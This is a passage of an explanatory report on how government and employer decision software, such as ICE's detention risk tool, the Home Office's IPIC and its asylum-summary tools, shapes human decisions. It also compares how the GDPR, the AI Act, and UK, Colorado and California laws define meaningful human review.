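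Later versions also changed what "flight risk" meant. ICE dropped many of the factors about community ties and instead gave weight to a person's date of entry, visa overstay or removal order. These facts may bear somewhat on whether a person will disappear, but Evans and Koulish argue that they mainly reflected whom the government wanted to deport. Supervisors reviewing a case still saw the rating labelled as risk. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) reports that most people rated "high" for flight risk got that rating automatically because they were in a fast-track procedure, even if they were seeking asylum and had family in the United States.

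People outside ICE could not easily challenge the ratings because, as Evans and Koulish explain, ICE kept the tool's output from migrants, their lawyers and the immigration judges who review detention. The rules also mistakenly placed some people with removal charges related to domestic violence in mandatory detention, although Congress had excluded those charges. ICE told these people in its paperwork that they could not ask a judge to review their detention, so they could get a hearing only by insisting on one anyway.

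Obtaining the scoring rules took more than six years of requests and litigation, and DHS at first replied that it had no such records. Evans and Koulish, who were among those who sued, oppose detention as the main means of immigration control, but their account of the scoring rests on DHS documents.

### The end of the release recommendation

On 5 June 2017, ICE stopped its risk assessment tool from recommending release for anyone. ICE also cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the tool began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Journal of Law and Economics, 2025), Hausman found that the change reduced releases, including releases on bond, from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

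Hausman used regression discontinuity in time, which estimates the trends in releases before and after the change, then measures the gap between them on the day of the change. People ICE processed on 4 June should have been much like those it processed on 6 June, so a sudden drop probably came from something that happened in between.

Koulish and Evans found that officers in the New York area began departing from the tool's advice in February 2017, soon after President Trump took office, and they see the June change as formalising a policy already under way. Such a gradual shift would appear in the trend before 5 June, not as a sudden drop on that date. But Hausman's method could not distinguish the effect of the software change from that of an order issued the same day to detain more people. Hausman also cannot separate the effect of losing the release recommendation from that of changes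 to the flight-risk scores, or compare the effects by nationality or race.

Invented figures illustrate how removing an option could halve releases even though officers kept the power to release people. The figures follow Hausman's finding that, before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost never rejected its advice to detain.

| Tool's output, per 1,000 people | Before: cases | Before: released | After: cases | After: released |
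|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 60 | 25 | – | – |
| Supervisor decides | 240 | 75 | 80 | 25 |
| Detain | 700 | 0 | 920 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 |

In this example, officers who previously never rejected a recommendation to detain now reject 25 out of 920, or just under 3 percent. They would have to reject about 8 percent to release as many people as before. In the real data, officers became only slightly more willing to depart from detention recommendations. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release, so an officer who disagreed with the new policy could still say so but had less chance of changing the outcome.

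Criminal court judges depart from recommendations more often than ICE officers do. Hausman cites one bail study in which judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. In Virginia, judges overrode 27 percent of the recommendations against alternatives to prison. Hausman suggests that ICE officers followed detention advice so closely because they lack a judge's independence.

The officers' own preferences probably mattered too. They had often ignored the tool when it recommended release, so it was far better at steering them towards detention than away from it. An agency that wanted to reduce detention might need to do more than change the software, such as having supervisors question every decision to detain a low-risk person. The natural experiment is strong evidence that management can use software to push officers further in a direction they already favour, but it doesn't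 show that management could push them the other way as easily.

Hausman concludes that agencies should make such changes openly, like any other change of policy. A public order to stop releasing people would have been easy to recognise and contest, particularly where the law required individual decisions. The software change had much the same effect, but each file still contained a risk assessment, an officer's response and a supervisor's approval.

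### IPIC and the effort of saying no

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what enforcement staff should do next. Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year obtaining documents about it through freedom of information requests. The Home Office gave its own account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and handles disputes over such requests.

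According to the Home Office's account in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), staff write IPIC's "business rules", which select records that meet certain conditions and recommend an action to consider. Managers can narrow the selection, and the software lists the results in order of priority. IPIC does not learn from data, though the International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system* calls it "AI-powered". The same paper reports that the tool manages the cases of roughly 41,000 people. A fixed rule can still steer officers, as the RCA's did.

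The records include health, vulnerabilities, detention history and, for people who wear electronic tags, location data. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* notes that thousands of people have had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in Home Office records. An officer who receives a recommendation based on such a record would have to check the underlying file to discover the mistake.

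Officers can accept or reject each of the software's recommendations, but rejecting one takes more work because only rejections require an explanation. Officers also have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection. Suppose an officer gets 40 recommendations a day, thinks ten are wrong and needs five minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting those ten would add 50 minutes of work a day, which the officer could avoid by accepting all 40.

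The Home Office replies that it sets no targets for acceptance and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. Accepting a recommendation also doesn't carry it out, because an officer must still enter the action in the main casework system. That second step gives the officer another chance to think, though someone who has already accepted the advice may treat it as data entry. Extra work doesn't always prevent overrides. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, child welfare workers rejected mistaken scores even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. They had useful information of their own, so the ability of IPIC's users to do the same depends largely on whether they have time to read the file.

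The two sides also disagree about which decisions the tool affects. Privacy International says the training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and the scheme under which EU citizens keep their right to live in Britain. The Home Office says IPIC only helps staff choose which case to move forward, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted this in November 2024 after reading the unredacted documents, which gives its view some weight. But the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold information, not whether the tool complied with data protection law.

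Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* reports that people whose cases go through IPIC receive no information about it. The Home Office argues that migrants could use the details to make their cases look unimportant and avoid enforcement. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the exact rules and weights, but a weaker one for hiding the tool's existence. People who know that software selected their file can ask whether the file describes them correctly, and they still cannot change their nationality to avoid selection.

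On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. The second tool helps officers conduct quarterly reviews of people on immigration bail who wear a GPS ankle tag. It can recommend keeping the tag or replacing it with a device the person carries, and the reviewing officer can only accept or reject the recommendation. A separate "harm score" sets the minimum time someone spends on the ankle tag. Privacy International argues that some of these steps involve so little human input that they are effectively automated. It wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in both tools.

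Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the regulator took up the complaint and that the Home Office used the second tool for more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days in 2023, about 21 a day.

### How the order of cases affects the outcome

The Home Office's distinction between prioritising a case and deciding it is weaker when staff cannot deal with every case. Suppose an enforcement team has 500 cases and can handle 50 a month. Even if its officers judge all 50 perfectly, whoever wrote the rules for ordering the list has chosen which 50 people face removal that month. If those rules put one nationality first, someone checking each decision individually would find nothing wrong.

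The Home Office's visa-streaming tool shows how sorting can also affect the decision. It sorted applications into green, amber and red, partly by nationality. Officers still decided every application, but they gave red ones more scrutiny. Privacy International says the Home Office agreed to withdraw the tool in 2020 under threat of litigation.

Extra scrutiny can produce evidence that seems to justify it. Suppose that 10 percent of applications from each of two countries contain a serious fault. Applications from the first country go into the red stream, where officers look closely and find 80 percent of the faults. Applications from the second go into the green stream, where officers find 40 percent. They refuse 8 percent of applicants from the first country and 4 percent from the second. An agency that used those refusal rates to set the next year's colours would put the first country in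 the red stream again, although its applications were no more likely to contain a serious fault.

Triage has a legitimate purpose, because giving every application the same attention wastes time on simple ones. One safeguard is to fully scrutinize a random sample of green applications, which would show whether the difference between the streams was real. Without such a sample, the officers' honest decisions feed the original bias back into the system.

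### Summaries of asylum interviews

A tool can influence a decision by selecting what an official reads, even if it doesn't recommend or rank anything. Home Office staff who decide asylum claims now use two tools of this kind, both built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers questions using the Home Office's notes on conditions in other countries. The search tool went into full use in July 2025 and the summarisation tool in April 2026, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by Open Rights Group, a digital rights group that wants both tools suspended.

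Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that the police let her go after her brother paid a bribe. Her statement is on page 31 of the transcript, but the summary mentions only that the police detained her and later released her. The summary is accurate, but omitting the bribe makes her fear of the police look exaggerated. An officer who reads only the summary could reasonably doubt her claim. The policy search could mislead the officer in a similar way by reporting that a country is generally safe while leaving out an exception for her ethnic group.

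Whoever writes the model's instructions also has some control over the decision. A model instructed to list inconsistencies would produce a different summary from one instructed to set out the reasons for the applicant's fear, even if both summaries were accurate. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees the instructions stay the same from case to case. The Home Office has refused to disclose the summarisation tool's instructions, so outsiders cannot assess what they emphasise.

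#### The Home Office's pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on small trials between May and December 2024. Officers given AI summaries spent 23 minutes (32 percent) less on each transcript than a comparison group. The search tool saved 37 minutes a case. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without each tool. These savings are useful because applicants can wait a long time for a decision.

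The results provide less evidence about the safety of the summarisation tool, because technical specialists checked every summary before the officers saw it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The finding about decision quality therefore applies to summaries that had passed a human check. If the error rate stayed the same in everyday use, 1,000 interviews would produce about 90 faulty summaries. Open Rights Group says that caseworkers have no duty to check the output against the source, and that the only oversight is a feedback inbox. Officers can use it to report obvious mistakes, but they are unlikely to report omissions they never noticed.

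Officers in the pilot could not easily trace statements back to the transcript, because the designers had left out references to keep the trial simple. Only 42 percent of those surveyed thought the summary gave the right amount of information, and 23 percent were not fully confident in it. The survey had only 26 usable responses, so 23 percent is about six people, too few to support a firm conclusion. The search tool did better on confidence, with 79 percent of its 39 respondents confident that it represented the policy notes accurately.

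In interviews, none of the 11 officers who had used the summaries thought the summaries had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, because officers cannot judge the effect of facts they never read. Applicants could check the summary against what they said, but they do not see it, and the Home Office does not tell them it exists. The pilot also had too few cases to test whether the tool affected some groups, such as people who spoke through an interpreter, more than others.

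Ministers defend the tool by saying that it cannot decide a claim. In *Asylum*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Alex Norris (2026) says that the designers followed the "human in the loop" principle and that the summary is only an aid. The evaluation adds that the tool replaces no stage of the process. Yet it saves time because officers spend less time on the transcript. Little may be lost if the officer conducted the interview and needs only a reminder of what the applicant said, but an officer who takes over someone else's case depends much more on the summary.

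Asylum decisions already vary widely between officials, so an accurate summary that highlighted the same kinds of fact in every case might make them more consistent. The published results cannot show whether this summary does. On 8 June 2026 the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the Home Office's refusal to release further information about the evaluation, partly to protect policy-making.

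### When American agencies must treat AI as high-impact

In the United States, a similar argument about human review affects which safeguards apply. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for AI in federal agencies. Under the memorandum, a system is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. For such systems, agencies must assess the likely effects, train users, and let the people affected appeal.

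DHS accepts that the memorandum presumes several of its tools to be high-impact, but has not classed them as such because staff do not rely fully on their output. Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, criticises this reasoning in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, using the example of surveillance towers made by the defence company Anduril. The towers scan the border and pick out what are probably people. DHS says the software "merely alerts" agents when something it has learned to recognise comes into view. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts largely determine where they go and whom they stop.

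Froude also claims, more broadly, that nobody can review an AI system's output without being influenced by it. The evidence on that is mixed. Admissions officers in the American university experiment made nearly the same decisions whichever score they saw, and the printout in Dane County changed only a small share of bail decisions. If any influence made an output "a principal basis", an agency would have to treat almost every search engine as high-impact.

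The narrower argument about the towers is stronger because the agents have no practical way to find people the software misses. DHS's test is whether a person makes the final decision, but a more informative test would measure how much decisions change when the software's output changes. The 2017 version of the RCA would easily pass DHS's test, since an officer and a supervisor handled every case, yet releases halved when ICE changed the tool's recommendations. An agency could run the same comparison on a current tool before deciding how to classify it.

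Classifying a tool as high-impact would still not guarantee anyone an appeal, because the memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer waive any of the required safeguards.

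## What the law accepts as human involvement

The test in Memorandum M-25-21 is whether software was "a principal basis" for a decision. Other laws use different tests, so a decision can meet one test but not another. Some laws apply only when no person was really involved, so an employer can avoid them by involving someone. Others apply no matter how much a person contributed, and set requirements for the employer or the person's work.

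A hypothetical dismissal shows how much the tests differ. Software in a warehouse records how often each packer scans a parcel. It finds a 47-minute gap in one woman's shift, rates her as "persistently idle" and recommends dismissing her. Her scanner had broken, and the maintenance log records the fault. Her manager approves the recommendation 20 seconds after opening it. At 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 80 words, so the manager has probably read only the recommendation.

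### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the worker have a human intervene, give her side and contest the decision.

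Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an employer cannot avoid it just by having someone click "approve", according to guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The warehouse manager may well have had the authority, but she did not look at the data.

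A harder case arises when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. The leading ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied information about her. She asked the agency how it had reached her score, and it declined to reveal the factors and their weights. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

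The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, explains that the Court relied on the German judges' statement that lenders refused applicants with poor scores "in almost all cases". The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, OQ could not use her right to an explanation against SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a formula it had never seen.

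Under SCHUFA, a court can check whether decisions draw strongly on a tool's advice by looking at the pattern of results, rather than at what a person was thinking. American immigration officers almost never rejected their tool's advice to detain, so a European agency with the same record would have trouble arguing that its officers made the decisions. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose the clearly recommended applicant only about 55 percent of the time, which hardly counts as drawing strongly on the advice.

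A high rate of agreement does not prove that the score caused the decisions, though. In Dane County, the commissioner agreed with the risk tool in 70 percent of the cases where he had not seen its advice. The Court also did not say what share of refusals is enough. For the packer, the ruling matters most if an outside vendor calculated her rating, because she might then have a claim against the vendor as well as her employer. She would have to show, using her employer's records, that managers dismiss nearly everyone the software picks out.

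### The Uber drivers

When Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts, courts in Amsterdam had to decide how much human involvement is enough for a decision not to count as fully automated. Uber had accused the drivers of fraud after its software detected suspicious patterns. Uber said a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and in March 2021 the district court accepted that the decisions were therefore not fully automated.

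The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that having a review team was not enough, because human involvement in the deactivations at issue had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts, and had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had.

The two courts differed mainly in how much they required the company to prove. A driver cannot know what a reviewer in another country read or for how long, so a court that accepts the company's general description leaves the driver unable to rebut it. The GDPR supports the appeal court's approach because it requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply. In the packer's case, the employer would have to explain what its manager did in 20 seconds, and a log of her clicks would help the packer more than the employer.

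### Britain's looser rule

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A token reviewer therefore does not count under the Act itself, whereas the EU left that point to guidelines and courts.

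The British Act generally allows solely automated decisions with safeguards, whereas the EU's Article 22 bans them unless an exception applies. Under the British Act, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule remains for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

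The packer's dismissal could therefore be lawful under this Act even if her employer admitted that the manager's click was meaningless, as long as the employer provided the safeguards. She might have a separate claim for unfair dismissal under employment law. That conclusion about the Act could change if the software had used her sickness records to explain the gap in her shift, because those are health data.

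The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful. These regulations could give employers and officials useful certainty. But the government is a large user of these tools, and Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office depends partly on whether an officer who accepts a recommendation has really taken part in the decision. A minister could settle such questions in the department's favour, subject to Parliament's approval.

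### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would cover the warehouse software however carefully a manager reviewed its advice. Article 14, on human oversight, is addressed mainly to the vendor, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

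- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Most of this corresponds to causal power and access to knowledge, two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer. The line on automation bias partly addresses a third, self-control. Vendors can add on-screen warnings, but in the Joint Research Centre's experiment a warning about discrimination had no visible effect on how closely professionals followed the advice.

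Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An employer that gave the warehouse manager 90 dismissals to approve in half an hour, or 20 seconds each, would find it hard to argue that it had supported her. If she had been trained, had a working override button and a free afternoon, and still took 20 seconds over each case, the vendor and the employer might both have complied, because these duties are to enable a person to oversee the system. They do not specify how long she must spend on a case or what she must read. Regulators can fine a company that neglects the duties, but neither article provides for the packer to be reinstated.

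#### The two-person check

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as searching security footage for a face. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second opinion helps only if it uses evidence other than the picture. Detectives in three counties accepted the false match that put Kimberlee Williams in jail. One phone call to establish where she had been that day would have been more useful than having another detective review the match. The Act requires two people to confirm a match but does not require them to look for different evidence.

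The check also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. One practical reason is that police looking for an armed man may have no time to find a second trained reviewer. But the exception is not limited to emergencies. It covers authorities whose mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation, though not a shop that wants to bar a suspected thief.

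#### The new dates

Vendors and employers were originally due to comply with the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. It entered into force on 27 July, only days before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the regulation also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. Until December 2027, a European worker dismissed by software has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national employment law.

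### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, also protects people who find work through an app, such as couriers. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. Unlike Article 22, it has no exception for consent or for decisions that a contract makes necessary. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

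The directive also requires platforms to have enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and forbids dismissing or disciplining them for doing that job. None of the other laws addresses so directly a manager's suspicion that rejecting too many recommendations will damage her career. The platform must give a courier who loses her account written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks.

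A 20-second approval is less certain to break the rule that a human must take the decision, because the manager is human and made the final click. A court could read the rule together with the requirements on competence and authority and conclude that a reflexive approval does not count as a decision, much as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber. National laws may settle the point, possibly in different ways.

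### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, in effect from 1 January 2027, takes a different approach to token review. Its duties apply when software "materially influences" an important decision in one of several fields, including employment, lending, health care and public benefits, even if the software did not decide alone. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or recommending. The listed fields do not include bail or sentencing.

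The law firm ZwillGen points out that the law has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. An employer could still argue that its reviewer exercised independent judgement and that the software therefore had no material influence. Under the statute alone, an official would then have to determine what had influenced the reviewer's decision.

The state attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, shift that problem to the employer. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, quotes the main provision. If software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial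 other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list has no such evidence, and neither would the warehouse manager, who spent 20 seconds on the case and opened nothing else.

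Presuming that a score influenced any decision-maker who saw it places the burden of proof on the side that has the evidence. The presumption would be wrong about the officers in the American university experiment, who saw a score for every applicant, since swapping it for a different one hardly changed whom they admitted. However, they could easily rebut it by showing that they also read recommendation letters. An applicant who had to prove influence would face the difficulty that Derek Mobley's co-plaintiffs have with Workday, because other people hold the records.

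An employer can also point to a decision that was inconsistent with the software's output, but this is more doubtful evidence than the other items on the list. Such a decision is relevant because someone who never disagrees with the software may not be thinking, but counting it as evidence gives employers a reason to collect disagreements. Suppose a tool gives the right advice about 95 of 100 applicants, and a recruiter overrides five recommendations at random to build a record. On average, she corrects 0.25 errors and adds 4.75. Selective adherence would also produce many overrides.

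#### What the packer would get

Because the employer cannot rebut the presumption, the packer has a right to an explanation and a right to correction. Within 30 days of the dismissal, the employer must describe in plain language what part the software played. She can also ask for inaccurate data to be corrected, such as the record that she was idle for 47 minutes. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so she cannot have the rating "persistently idle" corrected, even though it is based on that mistake.

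She can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the statute defines more precisely than any of the European laws. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider available and relevant primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". The reviewer must also understand the tool's purpose, limitations and main factors, though not its source code. In her case, the maintenance log is the obvious primary evidence. Staney reports that the rules require the employer to finish the review within 45 days and prohibit the use of AI to assist in it.

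This review comes after the decision. If the employer uses all the time allowed, the packer could go about 75 days without wages, waiting 30 days for the disclosure and another 45 for the review. The employer owes her a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that a company with thousands of rejected applicants or dismissed workers will surely test. She cannot sue under this law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. She can still bring claims under existing law, such as for discrimination.

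The law excludes tools that a person uses only to summarise or organise information for administrative review, so it may not cover some software that influences decisions. If the warehouse software had only summarised the packer's week, without giving a score or recommendation, the employer would have a good argument that the law did not apply. But if that summary had mentioned the 47 minutes and left out the broken scanner, the manager might still have dismissed her.

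#### The dispute over the rules

Business groups wanted a weaker presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption to the statute's wording. Crenshaw also asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties, and objected that the state had not published an estimate of compliance costs. The request for more time is fair, since the attorney general adopted the rules six weeks before the law takes effect. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules.

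The packer may have to wait for all of this. Staney notes that the adopted rules are not yet final. In a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, a court has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

### California's two tests

California has one rule that applies when no person is involved in a decision and another that requires a person to find evidence. The first is part of the state's privacy regulations, and its duties for automated decision systems begin on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside other relevant information, and be free to reach a different decision based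 on that review.

The warehouse manager fails the second part, so the regulations would cover the software if the company is large enough, for example because its annual revenue exceeds roughly $28 million. The company would have to give workers notice beforehand and generally let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. If the manager had spent ten minutes on the file, the regulations would not have applied. Colorado's rules would still presume that the software influenced her decision, and she would need evidence to rebut that.

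Under the second rule, Senate Bill 947, an employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone on the basis of software alone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that if an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. The law applies from 1 July 2027 and gives workers rights to notice and data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Labour unions sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and possible penalties.

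According to *SB 947*, a California Legislature analysis written before the final vote, legislators intended a human reviewer to investigate independently and gather material such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews, the worker's output and witness interviews. The employer could not use the software's output to dismiss the worker if the reviewer could not corroborate it or concluded that it was inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

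This is the strictest rule for the packer's case because it requires the investigation to happen before she loses her job. A reviewer who interviewed her would quickly hear about the scanner. But a reviewer told to corroborate a conclusion will often find some support for it, and two old warnings for lateness might seem to confirm that the packer is idle. The duty to drop misleading output helps only if the reviewer also looks for evidence against the conclusion.

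The word "primarily" will also cause disputes. An employer might say that the software was one factor among several, and that its manager gave more weight to her own impression of the worker. That claim would be implausible if she spent 20 seconds on the decision, but much harder to disprove if she spent five minutes.

### The tests side by side

The table shows how each law would treat the packer, assuming the law is in force and applies to her employer. For the Platform Work Directive, the example is instead a courier who has lost her account.

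| Law | What triggers it | What the human must do | Who must show it | The 20-second dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing, including a score that others draw on strongly | Consider the relevant data, with authority and competence to change the result | The employer | Probably counts as automated, and is unlawful unless an exception applies |
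| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Take a meaningful part, judged partly by the extent of profiling | The employer | Probably counts as automated, but is allowed with safeguards |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system, whoever decides | Be able to understand, override and stop it | The vendor for the design, the employer for staffing | Not unlawful in itself, but may reveal poor training or support |
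| Platform Work Directive | Closing or restricting a platform worker's account | Take the decision, and review it on request | The platform, which must give written reasons | Unclear whether a click is enough |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Material influence, presumed if the reviewer saw the output | On request, review primary evidence without defaulting to the output | The employer, to rebut the presumption | Lawful, but the packer can ask for a review afterwards |
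| California privacy regulations | Software that substantially replaces human decision-making | To stay outside the rules: interpret the output, analyse it with other information and have authority | In practice the business, which holds the records | Covered, so duties on notice and on opting out or appeal generally apply |
| California, SB 947 | Sole or primary reliance on software to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the output with other information | The employer, which must gather the support | Unlawful |

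The American state laws in the table give migrants and defendants little protection because they mainly regulate businesses, and states cannot control how federal agencies decide whom to detain. In Europe, the AI Act covers all three fields. The GDPR covers hiring and most immigration decisions, while separate EU data protection rules limit automated decisions in criminal justice.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

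Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Yiling Chen, thinks many rules of this kind do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them depend on people noticing when software is wrong and correcting it without adding mistakes of their own, which people generally do badly.

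He also argues that the rules make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency that could not defend a tool on its merits can point to the official who makes the final decision. If the tool causes harm, that official can become a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that belongs to the people who chose the tool.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court and the Department of Homeland Security have both treated human involvement as a reason to require less of software. In Eric Loomis's case, the court accepted a secret formula partly on the grounds that the judge still made the decision. The department reasoned similarly when it declined to treat several of its tools as high-impact.

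The evidence that people cannot oversee software is too mixed to fully support Green's argument. Child welfare workers were less likely to follow mistaken scores. Under a wide range of assumptions, Dane County's commissioner did better alone than his tool would have done. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff took part, though the cases may have differed. In these examples people usually had information that the software lacked, and the better laws try to ensure that reviewers have such information. Colorado requires reviewers to consider primary evidence, which puts them in a better position than if they only had to be "in the loop".

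Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price give another reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that lawmakers often add a person without thinking about what the person is for, but point out that correcting errors is only one possible job. A person may also be there to give reasons, treat someone with respect, slow a process down or answer for the result. The packer might value a conversation with her manager even if it made dismissals no more accurate on average. This reply is less convincing when the manager spends 20 seconds on the case, since the manager then does none of those jobs.

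It is also unclear how often oversight rules cause organisations to adopt bad tools. A warehouse that wants to save managers' time would probably buy the software anyway, and without a rule it could dismiss people automatically, with no manager involved. Green would need to show that some agencies or courts would have refused a tool if they couldn't put a person in charge of it. Loomis's case makes that plausible for one court, but nobody has measured how often it happens across many courts.

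His criticism is strongest against laws that no longer apply once a person takes part in the decision. Under Article 22 and California's privacy regulations, a company can avoid duties by adding a reviewer, and the affected person then loses rights whether or not the reviewer improves the decision. The criticism is weaker against the AI Act, whose other requirements for data quality, testing and record-keeping remain however many people check the output. Colorado's law falls between the two. A company can still avoid duties by showing that a person judged the case independently, but it needs evidence from that case and cannot rely on the reviewer's job title.

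Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shares some of this suspicion of overseers but would keep them and build checks on their competence and incentives into the surrounding institutions.

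Requiring evidence first would have stopped the warehouse from assuming that its manager would catch mistakes. But Green wrote about governments, and a private employer has no electorate to approve its software. Good evidence also takes a long time to gather and may not apply elsewhere. Dane County's trial recruited cases for two and a half years, and the researchers learned mostly about one commissioner.

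## Designing and running systems that people can control

Canada already makes its federal departments assess software before they use it, much as Ben Green recommends, and the EU will soon require something similar. Both assessments are mostly forms that agencies fill in about their own systems. These can stop a bad project early, but most of the work of keeping people in control comes later, when an agency divides up the cases, designs the reviewer's screen and job, and checks the results.

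### Deciding whether to use a system at all

Canadian departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that assists or replaces an official's judgement about a client. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels. The table matches these levels with the duties in the 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

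| Level | Risk score | Likely effects | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Software may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | Software may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A person | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person | Treasury Board |

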